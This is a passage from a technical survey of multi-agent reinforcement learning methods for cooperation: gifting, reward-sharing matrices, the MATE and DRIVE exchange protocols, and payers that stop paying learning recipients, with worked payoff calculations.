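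The set-up also made it hard for gifts to become lasting incentives. Lupu and Precup cite two conditions that biologists consider necessary for reciprocal altruism, in which one animal gives something up to help another and gets help back later. Animals must have many occasions to help, and they must be able to recognise cheaters, who accept help without returning it. Harvest offers many occasions, but its agents cannot tell their neighbours apart, so they cannot reserve gifts for those that give back. An agent's best response is therefore to accept gifts and give none. Giving every agent a visible identity would remove this obstacle, although each agent might then have to learn a separate gifting policy for every other agent.

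### A stag hunt with gifts

Gifts that fade can still do lasting good if they matter only while agents are choosing between two stable outcomes. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, study this case. Their main example is a Stag Hunt, in which two agents hunt together for a large reward or forage alone for a small, safe one. In the medium-risk version the payoffs are:

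| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| **Agent 1 forages** | 1, −6 | 1, 1 |

Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both pure Nash equilibria, meaning that each agent plays a fixed action and neither could gain by switching alone. Hunting together gives each agent 2, but a lone hunter gets −6. Foraging always gives 1. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting yields $2p-6(1-p)=8p-6$ on average, so it is better than foraging only if $p$ exceeds 7/8. With a lone-hunter payoff of −2 (low risk) the threshold is 3/4, and with −10 (high risk) it is 11/12. Two learners that start out acting roughly at random are below all these thresholds and usually learn to forage.

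Wang and colleagues let each agent attach a zero-sum gift of 10 to either hunting or foraging. Suppose agent 1 hunts while agent 2 forages and gives. Agent 1 gets −6 + 10 = 4 instead of −6, and agent 2 gets 1 − 10 = −9. The failed hunt gives agent 1 more reward than foraging without a gift, or even a successful hunt. Wang and colleagues argue that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting in this way, so agents keep trying it long enough to learn that hunting is worthwhile when both do it.

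The payoffs support only part of this argument. A gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so agent 1 would have received 1 + 10 = 11 by foraging, and hunting alone is still worse by 7. A Q-learner's estimates might not reflect this because they come from different moments. If it received a gift when it hunted and none when it foraged, it compares 4 for hunting with 1 for foraging. A learner that follows the exact gradient of its expected payoff avoids this error because the expected gift adds the same amount to the value of every action and cancels out.

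Yet Wang and colleagues find that gifting also helps exact-gradient learners, in the sense that mutual hunting becomes the end point from more starting policies. Since the gifts an agent receives have no effect on its gradient, the improvement must come from the cost of the gifts it gives. In their model each action $a$ has a score that determines its probability $\pi_a$, and the score changes at the rate

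$$\pi_a\,(\mu_a-\bar\mu)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the expected payoff of that action and $\bar\mu$ is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time and spend 20% each on foraging, hunting with a gift and foraging with a gift. The partner hunts 60% of the time, so hunting pays −1.2 on average and foraging pays 1.

If gifts had no value, the average payoff would be −0.32. The score for hunting without a gift would fall at a rate of 0.35, and the score for foraging without one would rise at 0.26. With gifts of 10, the average payoff, excluding gifts received, drops to −4.32, so both actions without a gift are far better than average. The score for hunting rises at 1.25 and the score for foraging at 1.06, because the agent hunts twice as often as it forages and the rate is proportional to $\pi_a$. The total probability of hunting rises, whereas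 it would have fallen without the gifts. The penalty for giving thus strengthens whichever gift-free action an agent already favours, and some pairs that favour hunting can pass the threshold before they stop giving. As in Harvest, the penalty on the giver has an effect that could be mistaken for a result of generosity.

With deep Q-networks, Wang and colleagues trained 1,024 randomly initialised groups of agents in each game. The table gives the share of runs that ended in mutual hunting:

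| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk Stag Hunt | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium-risk Stag Hunt | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low-risk Stag Hunt | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, repeated for 10 rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Among the one-shot games for two agents, gifting helps most where hunting alone is most dangerous. At medium risk, the gain shrinks as the group grows. In the low-risk game, gifting may do slight harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two extra actions make exploration harder, although a drop of 3.4 points over this many runs could also be chance. Even at best, about four runs in five still ended without mutual hunting. The gift also has to be large, and the experiments show that it must grow with the risk to have any effect. At 10, it is five times what an agent earns from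 a successful hunt.

### Why this need not work in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Wang and colleagues prove that zero-sum gifts neither create nor remove pure equilibria in one-shot games. With $N$ agents, each gift $g_i$ split equally among the others, and $\mu_i(\mathbf{s})$ for what the original game yields when the agents take actions $\mathbf{s}$, agent $i$ receives

$$\mu_i(\mathbf{s})-g_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j$$

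Agent $i$ gets more by setting $g_i$ to zero, whatever the others do. At any pure equilibrium, no agent gives, and the remaining actions form an equilibrium of the original game.

In the Stag Hunt this does no harm, because mutual hunting is already an equilibrium and the gifts only have to influence which equilibrium the learners reach. The Prisoner's Dilemma has mutual defection as its only equilibrium, so temporary gifts have no better equilibrium to steer the learners towards. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent whose partner cooperates gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the partner also gives it 2, it gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so defecting still yields 1 more.

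The payment of 1.1 described at the start changed the recipient's choice because the giver paid it only for cooperation. An agent that chooses its gift and its move at the same time cannot base the gift on the other agent's current move. In a repeated game, it can base the gift on the previous round, and Wang and colleagues note that this may create new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. Their repeated experiment used the Stag Hunt, so it leaves open whether learners would find such an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

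### Later comparisons of the funding rules

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, ran that test with Q-learning agents whose estimates came from simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. With each move, an agent also chose whether to give, so giving never used up a turn. A gift was worth 1, the fixed budget was 10 per episode, and each pair trained for 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds, with 15 runs per setting.

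In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents under the zero-sum rule soon stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, as did agents without gifts. Agents with a budget gave more often, though at a fluctuating rate, and had brief periods of cooperation as well as periods in which one agent exploited the other. In a low-risk Stag Hunt, zero-sum agents failed to learn to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate, while budget agents partly succeeded. In Chicken, where each agent does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, agents under the zero-sum rule ended close to the greatest possible inequality, while results under budget gifting improved late in training.

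This reverses the ranking from Harvest, where only zero-sum gifting helped. That makes sense if the Harvest result depended on tagging, because these matrix games have no tagging beam to learn to use, and agents that lose reward by giving learn only to stop giving. Quantum circuits are an unusual choice of learner, and they learned worse than an ordinary neural network in a version of Harvest, but they are unlikely to explain the failure in the matrix games. With the same kind of learner, a protocol that exchanges reward tokens by a fixed rule produced mutual cooperation in more than 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

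A comparison using neural networks gave much the same result. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but the coin's owner loses 2 if another agent takes it. The paper reports the share of coins that went to their owners, averaged over eight runs. In a two-agent version with all rewards divided by ten, the share was 0.54 with budget gifting, 0.50 with zero-sum gifting and 0.50 without gifts. With six agents it was 0.16 in all three cases. These shares are close to the one half and one sixth expected if agents pick up every coin regardless of who owns it. LIO reached 0.69 with two agents but only 0.17 with six.

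In their version of Harvest, total reward was 1,232 with budget gifting, 1,230 with zero-sum gifting and 1,220 without gifts, each with a margin of error of at least 20. Agents without gifts did about as well as agents using any other method, so a benefit from gifting was unlikely to show up in this game.

The size of the gift may have contributed to the poor result in the scaled-down Coin Game. Altmann and colleagues kept the default settings of the methods they compared, and in Lupu and Precup's design a gift is worth 1. When each coin is worth 0.1, an agent that makes a zero-sum gift loses as much reward as it would get from ten coins. In the later paper on DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues remark that researchers have reused the value of 1 across several methods without examining it. A builder should set the size of the gift relative to what the recipient gives up by changing its behaviour,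 and recheck it whenever the environment's reward scale changes.

Agents can still learn to gain cooperation by giving reward as an ordinary action. In Escape Room, the agents that Yang and colleagues tested with a reward-giving action sometimes did so. They decided separately whether to give reward to each of the other agents. When the recipient is clear and the return is large and immediate, exploration can sometimes reveal the benefit of giving, but not reliably.

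### When nobody can see the gift

Lupu and Precup's agents could not see who had given them a reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) isolates this kind of problem in a game where the gift is an object instead of a reward. Two agents share a small grid with two doors and a single key. Each agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger collective reward once both doors are open. Whoever uses the key first must therefore drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or never had it.

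An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, and the collective reward arrives in the same episode. Both facts make dropping the key easier to learn than giving away reward. Yet Malenfant and Richards found that all nine algorithms they tested, each with some memory of past observations, earned the collective reward less often than agents acting at random. Several, including three methods designed to divide credit for a team's reward among its members, stopped dropping the key altogether. Others learned to open their own door and then kept the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem.

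Adding each agent's own last action to its input helped only plain actor-critic agents. They earned the collective reward much more often than random agents, though with large swings during training. When Malenfant and Richards supplied the last eight actions in scrambled order, success fell almost to zero, so the agents were relying on the order of events. With the last action as input, an agent with memory can connect a later reward to the moment it let go of the key.

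To reduce the swings, Malenfant and Richards add a correction to the policy gradient. It rescales the collective-reward part of the gradient by the log-probability of the agent's final action. The idea comes from LOLA, but this version uses only the agent's own policy. Over 26,000 episodes, it succeeded more steadily than the uncorrected method and two versions of LOLA. It requires the designer to separate the reward into individual and collective parts. The derivation also assumes that the episode has already succeeded, so the experiments support the method better than the mathematics does.

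They also tried changing the rewards. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made agents succeed sooner. A penalty for every step an agent held on to the key after opening its door seemed to have the unintended effect of making agents avoid the key altogether. Penalizing agents for failing to pass something on may likewise teach them not to acquire it.

The agents that Kölle and colleagues trained saw both players' previous moves but not their gifts, so they could not make their next move depend on having just given or received one. This may be part of the reason gifting helped them so little. Adding an agent's recent gifts to its input is a small change, worth trying before concluding that the agent cannot learn to give.

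## Sharing reward by weights or exchange rules

Agents that can choose whether to give reward usually learn to stop giving it. Reward sharing removes this choice by having agents commit to pass on fractions of their reward, which a program then transfers. An exchange rule also runs automatically, but it calculates each transfer from how well the agents are doing at that moment. In both cases, the agents only have to learn how to act, and the designer has to get the size of the transfers right.

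### Reward sharing as a matrix

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, describe a sharing arrangement as a matrix $\mathbf{T}$. Its entry $t_{ij}$ is the fraction of agent $i$'s extrinsic reward that goes to agent $j$, and $t_{ii}$ is the fraction agent $i$ keeps. Every row sums to 1, so the payments are balanced. Agent $i$ then learns from

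$$r'_i=\sum_j t_{ji}\,r_j$$

The paper writes this as the product $\mathbf{T}\vec r$, which is correct only when $\mathbf{T}$ is symmetric. With unequal shares, a program has to transpose $\mathbf{T}$ first.

In the simplest arrangement, all $n$ agents keep the same fraction $s$ and split the rest equally among the others:

$$r'_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

At $s=1$ nobody shares, and at $s=1/n$ every agent receives the group's average. Agents share losses the same way they share gains. A share is a commitment that something has to enforce, unlike a zero-sum gift. The agents must also value reward in the same units.

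### How large a share makes cooperation pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that defects gains 1 and costs its partner 2, whatever the partner does. If each agent keeps $s$ and receives $1-s$ of its partner's reward, defecting gains it $s$ and loses it $2(1-s)$. Cooperating is better when $s<2(1-s)$, which means that each agent must keep less than two thirds. With $s=0.6$ the payoffs become:

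| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.2 against either move. Willis and colleagues call the limiting value of $s$ the game's self-interest level. In their own Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 3, so the level is 3/4. A lower level means a harder dilemma, because agents have to give up more of their reward before cooperating becomes the better choice.

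An agent's behaviour depends on how much of its partner's reward it receives as well as how much of its own it gives away. If it keeps a fraction $k$ of its own reward and receives a fraction $h$ of its partner's, it cooperates when $k<2h$. An agent that gives away half its reward and gets nothing back still does better by defecting.

Equal sharing becomes expensive in larger groups. Suppose cooperating costs an agent $c$ and adds $b$ in total to the others' rewards. The agent recovers only $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of that benefit, so it cooperates when

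$$s<\frac{b}{b+(n-1)c}$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, each agent can keep up to three quarters of its reward in a group of two, three fifths in a group of three, and one quarter in a group of ten.

Players can avoid this by directing their shares to particular players. In one three-player game that Willis and colleagues analyse, the players form a ring and each player's cooperation benefits only the next one. Each player needs to give a share of its reward only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. A quarter is enough in a ring of any size. When cooperation benefits everyone equally, directing the shares does not reduce how much each player must give away.

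The best matrix for a given game can be found with a linear program that maximizes the smallest fraction of its own reward that any agent keeps, while ensuring that every agent prefers to cooperate. By definition, each agent must prefer this for every combination of the others' choices, which gives $n\,2^{n-1}$ inequalities. For 20 agents that is about ten million, unless the game's structure makes most of them redundant.

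### Measuring the threshold by training agents

Grid games have no payoff table from which to calculate a threshold. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training. They used seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup and began without sharing, adding players one at a time. In Harvest, groups of up to four left enough apples to regrow, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Starting from these selfish policies, they introduced sharing and increased it in steps, with 9,000 episodes at each step and five runs per game. The table gives the average total reward near the threshold:

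| Fraction each agent keeps | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues take the largest fraction whose total is not statistically worse than the best one. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, so agents had to give away roughly 70% of their reward or more. The Harvest result is clear because the total nearly doubles in one step. The Cleanup estimate depends on the statistical cutoff, since 0.29 failed with a p-value of 0.06 against a cutoff of 0.1 but would have passed at the more common 0.05.

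In one recorded Cleanup run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards. Sharing did not make the groups efficient, however. The best combined total of the seven Harvest agents was still lower than what a single agent collected alone.

The estimated level is cautious because it is low enough to make even agents with selfish habits cooperate. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had never met others, the agents could keep a slightly larger fraction of their own reward and still learn to cooperate, though more slowly. In both games, agents at the threshold did better than agents that learned from the group average, probably because an agent can more easily tell which of its actions worked when it keeps a larger share of its own reward.

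The third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows why a builder should check for a social dilemma before adding a channel for sharing reward. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones reward everyone. Sharing slightly lowered the total reward. Selfish agents were already better off eating green mushrooms, although the game looks like a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when others eat the new ones. Selfish agents that didn't eat green mushrooms had failed to discover this benefit.

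### Shares that depend on how others behave

A fixed fraction pays helpful and harmful neighbours alike. In LASE, agent $i$ recomputes the fraction for each other agent $j$ at every step:

$$w^{ij}=\frac{Q^i(o^i,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\hat\pi^j(a')\,Q^i\big(o^i,(\mathbf a^{-j},a')\big)}{(N-1)\,(\max Q^i-\min Q^i)}$$

$Q^i$ is agent $i$'s estimate of its own future extrinsic reward given everyone's actions. The sum is the reward agent $i$ would have expected if $j$ had acted as usual while the others' actions stayed the same. A second network estimates what $j$ can see, then predicts how $j$ usually acts, $\hat\pi^j$. The maximum and minimum are taken over $j$'s possible actions. The fraction cannot exceed $1/(N-1)$, so an agent never gives away more than it earns. Kong and colleagues set negative values to zero.

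In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LASE gives a partner a smaller share of reward as that partner becomes more reliable. A partner's cooperation adds 2 to agent $i$'s reward. If agent $i$ expects cooperation with probability $p$ and the partner cooperates, then, ignoring later rounds, the formula's numerator is $2(1-p)$ and its denominator is 2, so the share is $1-p$. The share is one half when the partner cooperates half the time but only one tenth when it cooperates 90% of the time. This may be why two LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled on cooperating about 93% of the time instead of always. When Kong and colleagues replaced the prediction with the assumption that partners act at random, agents in Cleanup passed on about 46% of their reward instead of 35% and performed only slightly worse.

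The formula also causes trouble when rewards are negative. An agent that gets −1 after mutual cooperation passes part of that −1 to the partner that helped it, which punishes the help. The LASE experiment avoided this by giving mutual cooperation a payoff of +1. With fixed shares, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which actions are best for an agent, because the agent receives the constant whatever it does. In LASE the share depends on the recipient's action, so a builder has to check the sign of the rewards.

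LASE gives the giver some protection. Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted partners, and the agent gave larger shares to the partner that always cleaned than to the one that only picked apples. In another test, the LASE agent joined three ordinary learners, one of which learned to clean in return for its gifts. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward raised that reward by a similar amount, but did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

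LASE computes its shares from a formula, whereas *Learning to Share* (2022), by Yi, Li and colleagues, learns them. According to Kong and colleagues, the method treats the choice of weights as a two-level optimisation problem, keeps the payments balanced, and trains the weights and policies together.

### Exchanging fixed tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, present MATE, a protocol in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. After each step, an agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected, usually by computing the residual

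$$TD_i(r_i)=r_i+\gamma V_i(\text{next})-V_i(\text{now})$$

where $V_i$ is its estimate of future reward. If the residual is zero or more, the agent sends a token worth $x$ to each neighbour as thanks. A neighbour adds $x$ to its own reward and makes the same check. It replies with $+x$ if the check succeeds and with $-x$ if even the token doesn't make up for its situation. Each agent learns from its extrinsic reward plus the largest token it received and the lowest reply.

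Write $R$ for the payoff of mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating against a defector. Two cooperators each end with $R+2x$. A lone defector sends a token and gets a rejection, which leaves it with $T-x$ and the cooperator with $S+x$. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if $R+2x\ge T-x$, and against a defector if $S+x\ge P$. Together these give the condition

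$$x\ge\max\Big(P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\Big)$$

With these payoffs the terms are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be worth at least 1. The calculation assumes that two defectors exchange nothing, but the protocol does not guarantee this. Agents that have come to expect −2 have a residual of zero, which is high enough to send a token. MATE still did as well as LIO and LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

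The payments add reward that the environment does not provide. With a token of 1, two cooperators each learn from a reward of +1, although their reward from the environment is −1. Phan and colleagues limit this added reward by counting only the largest token and the lowest reply, so the amount created per step grows linearly with the number of agents rather than quadratically.

Agents exploited tokens that were too large. In the Coin Game with four agents, a token above 1 often let a single agent bribe the others to move away, after which it collected the coins alone. In Harvest with 12 agents and a token of 4, agents that could see each other gained more by standing idle and exchanging tokens than by picking apples, while those with no neighbour in view picked greedily. Unequal tokens also reduced cooperation. When Altmann and colleagues gave one agent tokens of 1 and the other tokens of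 2, the pair cooperated less than with two equal tokens of either size, and a larger gap made the result worse. The agent with the larger token could steer its partner, which had little influence in return.

*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) replaces the fixed token with one that adapts during training. The agents share signals of how much they have improved and penalise themselves for inequality. In a four-agent game, this version learned faster than MATE and did better on several other measures.

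### Exchanging reward differences

DRIVE replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. Altmann and colleagues have every agent do the following after each step:

1. Agent $i$ updates $\bar u_i$, its average reward so far in the current round of training.
2. It computes the same residual as in MATE. If this is zero or more, it sends its latest reward $u_i$ to every neighbour as a request.
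3. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference $\Delta_{i,j}=\bar u_j-u_i$, which is negative if the neighbour has been doing worse.
4. Agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i^{\text{DRIVE}}=u_i-\min_j\Delta_{j,i}+\min_j\Delta_{i,j}$$

The first minimum covers the requests that $i$ answered, and the second covers the replies it received. Either term is zero if there were none.

Suppose a defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −3, with an average of −3. The defector is doing better than it expected and sends a request of 0. The cooperator is doing worse and sends nothing. It replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward becomes 0 + (−3) = −3, and the cooperator's becomes −3 − (−3) = 0. The two agents have swapped rewards. When both do the same thing, the differences are zero and nothing changes:

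| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better than defecting whichever move the other agent makes, and the same holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann and colleagues prove this about the payoffs, but they do not prove that learning agents will reach mutual cooperation.

The full swap happens only after the cooperator's average has fallen to −3. If an agent defects once after 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, its partner's average is −1.02. The defector ends that round with −1.02, hardly less than the −1 it would have got by cooperating, and the partner ends with −1.98. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky step does not trigger a large transfer, but this also means that an agent loses almost nothing by defecting occasionally.

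The formula has another consequence. When an agent sends a request, its own latest reward cancels out:

$$u_i+\min_j(\bar u_j-u_i)=\min_j\bar u_j$$

The agent ends with the average reward of its worst-off neighbour, adjusted for any requests the agent answered. This removes the gain from exploiting a neighbour, but an agent that earns more through skill or hard work also loses its advantage. The experiments used games in which all agents have the same role, so they provide little evidence about how DRIVE affects a group with specialised workers.

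### When the scale of rewards changes

The designer of a payment channel may not know how large the rewards will be, or the rewards may drift as prices change or sensors wear out. Multiplying all rewards by $c>0$ and adding $b$ preserves a Prisoner's Dilemma. In DRIVE, this change multiplies every reward difference by $c$, while $b$ cancels within each difference, so the agent learns from $c\,u_i^{\text{DRIVE}}+b$. If training then rescales returns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy updates are the same as before the change.

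The proof requires the same $c$ and $b$ for all agents throughout a round of training. It does not cover rewards that are capped or change only in some states, or errors that affect a single agent. For example, if an error adds 3 to only the cooperator's rewards, its reward of −3 becomes 0, so it replies with 0 and the defector avoids the penalty.

MATE's condition fails when rewards are rescaled, since rewards five times as large require a token of 5. Standardising the returns does not help, because it rescales the sum of reward and token, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Altmann and colleagues point out that rescaling also affects LIO, because its payments are capped. When rewards are $c$ times as large, the extra LIO must pay for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 1 to $c$.

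Altmann and colleagues tested four patterns of changing rewards during training. In one, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size. In another, they began at ten times the original size and rose in steps. In the other two they shrank, one through steady decay and one through fading oscillations. LIO's payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma were capped at 3, which was too low after the halfway point under steady growth and from the start under the stepwise pattern. The cap cannot explain trouble when rewards shrink, but even a small error in a payment can then outweigh the rewards.

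LIO maintained its performance only in the Coin Game with four agents, and the oscillating pattern hurt it most. MATE withstood only steady growth in Harvest, and its agents sometimes did worse than agents without any payments. Three of the patterns had little effect on DRIVE. Under the oscillating pattern, its performance dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

### What an agent gains by breaking the rules

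Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent departs from the MATE protocol. The agent either ignored the exchange completely, sent no tokens, or sent tokens but disregarded the replies and so avoided any penalty. In the Coin Game with four agents, each kind of deviation lowered the group's total reward, though the group still did better than agents without MATE. Ignoring the exchange completely did the most harm. In Harvest with 12 agents, where each agent exchanges tokens only with those it can see, the deviations made no difference.

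These results are for the group as a whole, and Phan and colleagues do not report the deviating agent's own reward. They also programmed the deviation instead of letting an agent learn it. The experiments therefore show that MATE tolerates one faulty agent, but not whether an agent gains by breaking the protocol.

Altmann and colleagues discuss deviations from DRIVE but ran no experiments with them. The main cases follow from the formula. In the earlier example, the defector has 0 and the cooperator has −3, and we again assume that the cooperator sends no request.

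If the defector sends no request either, it receives no reply and keeps its 0, while the cooperator keeps its −3. Altmann and colleagues list the same outcome but argue that such an agent forfeits the benefits of the exchange. In this game the defector has no benefits to forfeit, because a reply raises the requester's reward only if the neighbour's average is higher, and no average can be higher than 0. As in the original dilemma, the cooperator would get −2 by defecting, so it will tend to learn to defect.

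A defector can do even better by under-reporting its reward. If it reports −5 instead of 0, the cooperator replies with −3 − (−5) = 2. The defector ends with 2, more than any outcome in the original game, and the cooperator ends with −5. Each further point of under-reporting moves another point from the honest agent to the dishonest one.

The assumption about the cooperator may not hold for long. Once the cooperator expects its low reward, its residual is no longer negative and it starts sending requests. An honest answer to a request of −3 would reduce the defector's reward by 3. To keep its gain, the defector also has to leave requests unanswered or lie in its replies.

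Agents can still lie in their replies. Suppose three agents cooperate, each with an average of −1, and one replies as if its average were −10. The others receive a difference of −9 and end with −10 each, while the liar ends with 8. Because the rule takes the lowest reply, one false low reply outweighs any number of honest ones. This conflicts with Altmann and colleagues' suggestion that DRIVE survives misreporting as long as most replies are truthful.

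Even when every agent is honest, DRIVE's exchange is balanced only between two agents. If a defector with a reward of 0 exploits two neighbours that get −3 each, both neighbours reply with −3. The defector counts only the lowest reply and ends with −3, but each neighbour gains 3 and ends with 0. The total rises from −6 to −3, so the exchange creates 3 points of reward. With two defectors and one victim, it destroys 3 points, because each defector loses 3 but the victim gains 3 only once. Replacing both minimums with sums would balance the exchange, because every difference would then count once for each side. Altmann and colleagues mention sums as an option but prefer the minimum, which gives the most exploited neighbour more influence. A builder whose agents exchange money would need to use sums or have someone cover any shortfall.

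### Estimating rewards instead of reporting them

Some methods prevent agents from misreporting their rewards by not requiring them to report rewards at all. In LASE, each agent judges the others by their effect on its own expected reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to the others' observations and actions to estimate how well they are doing. The agent uses these estimates in a preference such as inequity aversion, which changes only its own learning, so no reward passes between agents.

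In Escape Room and Cleanup, these agents matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total, but most of the extra went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues assume that each agent can see the others' observations and actions during training, which separate owners might refuse to reveal. The estimate is also based on what the observer would have earned in the other's place, so it can be wrong when agents value outcomes differently, even if nobody lies.

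## How givers stop paying and recipients hold out

A giver that learns what to pay can learn to pay less, unlike an automatic sharing or exchange rule, and the recipient may stop cooperating in response. Which of them loses depends largely on how quickly the recipient's behaviour responds to the payment.

### Stopping payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a giver defects and pays 1.2 from its own reward whenever the recipient cooperates. Both agents do better than under mutual defection. Once the recipient cooperates reliably, the giver can stop paying, and until the recipient learns to defect again the giver keeps everything:

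| | Giver | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Giver defects and pays 1.2 for cooperation | −1.2 | −1.8 | −3 |
| Payment stops, recipient still cooperates | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The total is the same in the last two rows, so a designer who monitors only total reward will miss the change.

How long the last row persists depends on the recipient's policy. In the exact update that Yang and colleagues derived, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an unpaid recipient's probability of cooperating falls by 0.1 per update. It drops from 99% to below 50% in five updates. But a policy network usually computes a score $z$ and converts it into a probability $\theta$ with a logistic function, which adds a factor to the update:

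$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(\eta_C-\eta_D-1)$$

At $\theta = 0.99$ the extra factor is about 0.01, so the fall to 50% takes roughly 1,100 updates, compared with about 130 for a recipient that starts at 90%. The more reliably a recipient has learned to cooperate, the longer it keeps cooperating without payment. A recipient that learns from sampled episodes also has to defect occasionally to discover that defecting has become better.

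In the first LIO experiments, Yang and colleagues saw a giver underpay in a version of Escape Room where one agent can only pull the lever and the other can only use the door. The lever-puller was an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and the other agent used LIO. Pulling the lever costs 1, and the lever-puller's average reward, counting payments, ended below the 0 it would have had by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that its exploration rate had fallen by then, so it might not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer covered its cost. The giver earned close to the maximum, so this is exploitation as defined here.

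The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which a LIO agent defected while an ordinary learner cooperated, for a collective reward near −3, is harder to interpret. An ordinary learner has no incentive function, so it never pays the LIO agent for cooperating, and the LIO agent does best by defecting. But the cost weight was zero in this game, so the LIO agent had no reason to stop paying, and the learner probably kept receiving payments. The learner's total reward, including payments, may have been higher than under mutual defection, but its extrinsic reward was close to −3, compared with −2 under mutual defection.

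### A recipient that keeps a running total

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, work out when a payer does best by paying first and then stopping. Their recipient is a mean-based learner: it keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely picks an action whose total is well below the best. Several common no-regret algorithms behave this way. In their example the recipient chooses among three levels of effort, and a success is worth 1 to the payer:

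| Action | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The payer offers the recipient a share of each success. A share just above 1/3 is enough to get the recipient to take action 2, and a share just above 2/3 is enough for action 3. If the payer offers either share in every round, it keeps about 1/3 per round.

Suppose the payer instead offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of $T$ rounds and nothing afterwards. The recipient takes action 3 during the first half, and by the halfway point actions 2 and 3 each have a running total of about $T/12$. After that, action 3 loses 1/2 per round and action 2 loses only 1/6. The recipient switches to action 2, because its total stays above zero (the total for doing nothing) until the last round. The payer averages 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, or 5/12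 overall, which is a quarter more than the best constant offer yields.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, it is optimal to make one constant offer for a time and then offer nothing. The proof treats time as continuous and assumes the recipient responds to the average of all offers so far. If two successive offers lead to the same action, the payer can replace both with their average and lose nothing. If the recipient is indifferent between two actions, a tiny extra payment makes them choose the more productive one. This leaves only plans in which the recipient's effort steps down one action at a time, and the best of these is the constant offer followed by nothing.

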